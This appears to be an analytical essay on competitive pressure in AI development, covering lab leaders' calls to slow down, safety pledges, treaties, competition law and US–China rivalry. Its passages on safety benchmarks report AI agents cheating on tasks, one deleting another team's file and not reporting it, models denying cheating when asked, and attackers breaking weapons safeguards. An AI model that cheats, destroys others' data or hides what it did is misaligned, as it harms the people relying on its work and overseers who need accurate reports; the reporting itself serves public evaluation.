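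Boeree has continued to describe the companies' leaders as reluctant. In *The Scouts*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, she said she knew a couple of leaders at AI labs who would like to spend longer testing their products, but feared that doing so would lose them engineers who wanted to work on the latest and best models. She thought they deserved some sympathy. Her account gives useful detail about why a company that is careful alone might fare so badly, but it rests on the kind of private conversation that Karnofsky distrusts.

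On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development needed to slow. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported that Altman wrote "we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs put aside years of feuding over nine hours.

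Musk's reply counts against Karnofsky's claim that Musk was unlikely to want a slowdown. But leaders may have changed their minds in the 14 months since the interview, rather than hidden their views all along. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced only "over the last few months".

We also can't tell from the statements which game the companies are in. In both versions of the two-company example, each company prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so each could sincerely call for everyone to slow down. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it would rush as soon as the other slowed. The test is whether a company delays a system once it has good reason to think its rivals will too. ABC News observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), published four days after the essay, that putting the agreement into practice was harder.

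The industry has made such promises before. After a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, many AI researchers and executives, eventually including Altman and Amodei, signed a list of principles. One principle asked teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the meeting, told The Last Invention that he found it depressing how some of the principles had aged.

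### Have they sacrificed safety?

All this is evidence of pressure, but it is harder to show that the pressure has made a company give up safety. Boeree points to products she thinks companies released too early. Microsoft's chatbot tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, Google's image generator drew black Nazis, and a version of ChatGPT flattered its users to a degree she found shocking. These failures suggest inadequate testing, but companies without serious rivals release faulty products too. Proof that a company shortened or skipped a planned test because a competitor was about to launch would be better evidence.

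Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry a few days before Amodei's essay. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build AI that can improve itself. An insider's accusation deserves more weight than an outsider's, but this one concerns the overall risk and doesn't identify a test that either company dropped.

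Amodei came closer to an admission when he wrote that companies should pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which implies that it isn't keeping up now. If a company doubles its safety team while its models become four times as hard to check, the models become less safe even though the company has cut nothing. Looking only for cancelled tests or smaller budgets would therefore miss part of what worries Boeree. But his statement doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to competition, since even a company with no rivals might improve its models faster than it learned to control them.

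Karnofsky also thinks there is a long list of measures that would make AI much safer and that a company could adopt without losing the race. If he is right, pressure from rivals doesn't excuse a company that neglects them.

### The race between the United States and China

Governments face a similar choice. The day after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he also said he wanted America to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that he didn't mind guardrails, but didn't want regulations to leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

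Each remark fits a different account of the race. If the dangers won't happen, there is little reason to slow down, as with the unworried rivals Karnofsky describes. If whoever wins AI wins everything, America should race even if China holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the objection to guardrails is that China has none, Chinese restraint could make guardrails acceptable, as in an assurance game.

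That would require trust, and there is little of it. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that by 19 November Xi was calling for cooperation on safety and Trump was rejecting global regulation. Xi's call, like the chief executives' statements, would be consistent with either game.

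Boeree told The Last Invention that the contest between the two countries terrified her. While everyone was cutting corners, she said, it was "just a race to who can go off the cliff the fastest". If there were no alternative, she would rather America won, because she values personal freedom and self-determination, but she doubted that anyone could win under current conditions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, her preference would count as enmity of less than 1, because she cares who wins but cares more about avoiding a disaster.

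## Who can change the contest: company leaders, governments or both

Boeree's two ways out of a trap are to change the rules and to persuade the players to accept a short-term loss. When she applied them to the news media on Clearer Thinking, she said both seemed "equally impossible, frankly". She still thinks large traps usually need both. Persuasion sometimes comes first. For example, she noted that people began to disapprove of cruelty to animals before any law forbade it. But people who hold back need to know that rivals won't profit from their restraint, and that takes enforcement. In AI, the players to persuade are mainly company leaders, while governments hold most of the power to enforce rules.

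### What made the treaties possible

Boeree's best evidence that rules can work comes from international agreements on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and Antarctica. Each had advantages that an agreement on AI may lack.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Member countries restricted CFC trade with non-members, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit America even if no other country did the same, so by that estimate America was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating could be detected because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen,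 and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Boeree told Hear This Idea that the world's nuclear stockpile had fallen from a peak of 60,000 warheads to around 12,000. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at about 70,000 in 1986 and counted about 12,500 warheads in 2023, including some 3,000 retired ones awaiting dismantling. The fall was slightly steeper than she said, but treaties produced only part of it. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without signing a treaty or agreeing to inspections. The treaties on long-range weapons relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. Both countries also kept more than enough warheads to deter an attack. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February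 2026.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, as Boeree says. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and lets members inspect one another's stations. But nobody was making money from Antarctica's minerals at the time, and the treaty's members didn't agree to ban mining until 1991.

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that until recently at most about five companies, all American, could build the most advanced models (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that the necessary chips came from one "small, disputed territory", evidently Taiwan. Whoever controls that supply could limit how much computing power anyone gets. But Amodei wanted America to use its control over chips to stay ahead of China, and China would have little reason to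 accept a joint limit if America kept using that control to win.

AI has no equivalent of the substitute refrigerants, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A model that can find security flaws in a company's software can also help an attacker exploit them.

Checking compliance is harder too. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but Amodei said even developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it. He estimated the cost of building a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years, so a limit based on spending or computing power would have to keep tightening.

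Boeree is excited about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques in disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. Similar techniques might let an AI company prove that it had run its safety tests without revealing how capable its system was. That would help with the problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. The proof would not show that the tests were good enough to catch a dangerous system.

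### Asking leaders to hold back

In her TED talk, Boeree said that regulation could help but argued that the people already competing had the most influence over the contest. She asked company leaders to acknowledge how destructive their incentives were and to give up some of their success for the greater good. She also suggested that companies compete to have the best security and do the most alignment research.

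When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher in AI alignment and game theory praised it but called this part speculative. Leaders who refused to play the game might "just get fired", the researcher wrote, so it matters how free they are to refuse and what they would lose by doing so. If a chief executive delays a launch and the board appoints a replacement who releases the product the next day, the refusal achieves almost nothing.

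Some leaders have more freedom than others. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, that Mark Zuckerberg alone controls Meta, that Elon Musk's xAI follows Musk's whims and that OpenAI has a "rubber stamp board". If he is right, the objection that a leader who slowed down would be dismissed doesn't excuse the leaders of these companies. But leaders also depend on their staff. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. If Boeree is right that engineers want to work on the newest models, a leader who slowed down might not get the same support.

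Companies rarely choose to wait, but Amodei told CFR that Anthropic delayed the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and didn't want to start a race. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the public's attention. Amodei said the delay "had real commercial consequences".

The delay did not prevent the race, but it didn't ruin Anthropic. CEO Interviews' *The making of Anthropic* reports that the company listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, which press coverage called the largest such listing ever. So a company can survive holding back once. But the evidence for its motives is Amodei's own account, and in 2022 Anthropic had few customers to lose. A six-month delay would cost far more now, and public shareholders would see the loss. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would control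 how fast it trained and released its models, and that neither investors nor politicians would push it into compromising on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' profits against a public mission. They can use that duty to defend a slowdown, but it doesn't require them to slow down.

Governments can also punish restraint. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post, Amodei offered to keep supplying the military until it could bring in a competitor "willing to do these things that we are not willing to do". If a competitor takes over the work, Anthropic will have kept its principles but lost the contract, and the military will still get what it wanted.

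### What became of the pledges

Boeree said several companies had taken steps in the right direction, including two pledges from 2023. Topol remarked in January 2024 that these were just words so far.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total quadrupled, the same amount would be only 5% of the new total. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible for the work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

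Anthropic's pledge lasted longer. Its responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of danger and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards. Amodei told CFR that other companies published similar policies within months. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter third-level safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, so the policy affected what the company released.

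But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. *Time* reported that under the new version the company would consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that stopping while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

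These changes are better evidence for Boeree's account of the pressure on companies than the rushed products she cites, because the companies themselves gave their rivals' behaviour as a reason. They also suggest a better kind of pledge. AI companies have mostly published the conditions under which they might do less, but they could promise to pause if their rivals did, with an outside body to check. Ricón's contract for the fish farms works in a similar way, since it binds nobody until everybody has signed.

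### Racing to the top

In a race to the top, a company gains something by being safer, and its rivals have to copy it to keep up. In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described two ways this could work. A company can invent a safety measure that rivals lose little by adopting, or a reputation for responsibility can help it recruit engineers its rivals also want.

Karnofsky drew on a farm animal welfare campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and fast-food companies to buy only eggs from cage-free hens. A handful of protesters was often enough to get a promise, because the change was cheap and the companies disliked bad publicity. He estimated that perhaps half the promises, or somewhat more, had been kept, and thought the campaign had achieved far more than lobbying for new laws would have.

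The comparison also suggests that a race to the top can't get AI companies to slow down. A grocer who switches to cage-free eggs still has eggs to sell, whereas an AI company that waits six months has nothing new to sell in the meantime. Rivals might copy a cheap filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, but they have much less reason to copy a delay. Karnofsky himself saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy.

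Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage space but deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and didn't report it. Across 25 scenarios, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

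Publishing these figures could reward better behaviour, because businesses have a reason to avoid an agent that cheats in more than half of its runs. It could also stop a company from relying on its general reputation, since models from the same company can differ. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

The tracker also measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. Here, too, lower figures are better:

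| Model | Cheating by agents | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Customers have less reason to pay for improvements in the last two columns. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the company. This harm is an externality, like the waste in the lake, and publishing a number doesn't make the company pay for it. Governments or insurers could make the company pay by attaching penalties or prices to the results.

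A low score also depends on the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but developers can still train for similar tasks. A test of released models also can't show whether a company is racing to build a more dangerous one.

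On Win-Win, Boeree and Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur who wrote *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), discussed a broader way of rewarding good conduct. In Rönn's reputational markets, people would bet on whether an organisation would do good or harm, and the odds would give it a score. Customers, investors and suppliers could then refuse to deal with organisations that scored badly. Chip suppliers would have the most power, since an AI company can't easily replace them.

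Prices in such a market could respond to a rumour that a company was about to skip its safety checks, which a fixed test could not do. But someone has to decide who won each bet, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a company made AI more dangerous. The market would be least reliable on the worst risks, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. A rich company could also bet on itself to improve its score, although other traders would profit if they spotted it.

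### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

If a company would lose too much by holding back alone, the companies could agree to do it together. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements that leave customers worse off, such as a deal between the two shops to end their price war. In America, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one.

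Good intentions are not enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. An American engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

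An earlier dispute shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI companies could do similar harm if it discouraged one of them from developing better safeguards.

Narrower agreements have a better chance under competition law. In 1999 the European Commission approved a pact between manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines, because customers would save on electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. A shared minimum standard for safety tests looks more like that pact than like a general slowdown. Competition law makes a private slowdown risky, but it lets American companies lobby together for a law that would impose one on all of them.

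### Rules, and who controls them

Boeree wants some regulation. She told Hear This Idea that it had been "our best mechanism thus far" for limiting the harm companies do to others, and gave casinos and polluting industries as examples. It hadn't worked perfectly, she said, but it had slowed the damage.

She also fears what governments might do with the power. She told Topol that central control over what people may read online would be an awful outcome, but so would giving terrorists instructions for making a pathogen worse than COVID. She wanted to avoid both "tyranny" and "self-terminating chaos", but didn't claim to know how. On Clearer Thinking she said the most robust coordination would probably be both centralised and decentralised. In AI, that could mean a law that requires testing by several independent organisations.

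In 2026 the American government gained a good deal of control without passing such a law. An executive order in June called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that this amounted to licensing in practice.

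A compulsory 30-day delay for every company can solve a problem that Boeree's appeal to leaders can't, because no company loses its place by waiting. Withdrawing only one company's models, however, gives the others a chance to catch up. An informal system also makes it harder for companies to know what they have to do, and easier for officials to favour one of them. Such a system is closer to the central power Boeree fears than a published safety standard would be.

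National rules would not end the race with China. Eighteen months before he called for a global slowdown, Amodei told CFR that laws could restrain companies in America and allied countries, but that it was "hard to imagine" two rival powers "slowing down significantly". He thought they might agree on something narrower, such as measures against AI systems acting on their own, especially if strong evidence of the danger appeared.

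### Blaming the game or the players

Boeree ended her TED talk by asking people to change the game instead of hating the players. If the incentives stay the same, replacing one chief executive with another may change very little.

But the owners in Alexander's example already had farms on the lake, whereas the founders of AI companies chose to enter the race. On Clearer Thinking, Boeree said it was a "one horse race", with only Google DeepMind in it, until OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta joined. Amodei said at CFR that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to see that more data and computing power would keep making AI better. He helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left because he thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and started a competitor, Anthropic. Critics of the company argue that its founders twice helped to speed up the race they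 warn about.

Founders can reply that somebody else would have built the technology, and that careful people are better to have at the front. That might be true, but every new entrant can say it, and each one adds to the pressure on the rest. The defence is stronger if a company can show that rivals have copied its safeguards than if it can cite only its intentions.

Boeree holds the players more responsible than her advice suggests. She told Topol that the problem was "twofold": the dilemma and the mindset of the people in it. She deeply respected some of the chief executives and thought they were trying not to fall into the trap. She suspected that others were competing for more personal reasons.

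A leader's blame therefore depends partly on the freedom that the forum commenter asked about. A chief executive whose board would fire them for delaying a launch has some excuse, but one who controls the company has less. Companies can also influence the rules they compete under. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill. A company that blames competition for its haste can't also blame competition for opposing a rule that would have bound its competitors too.
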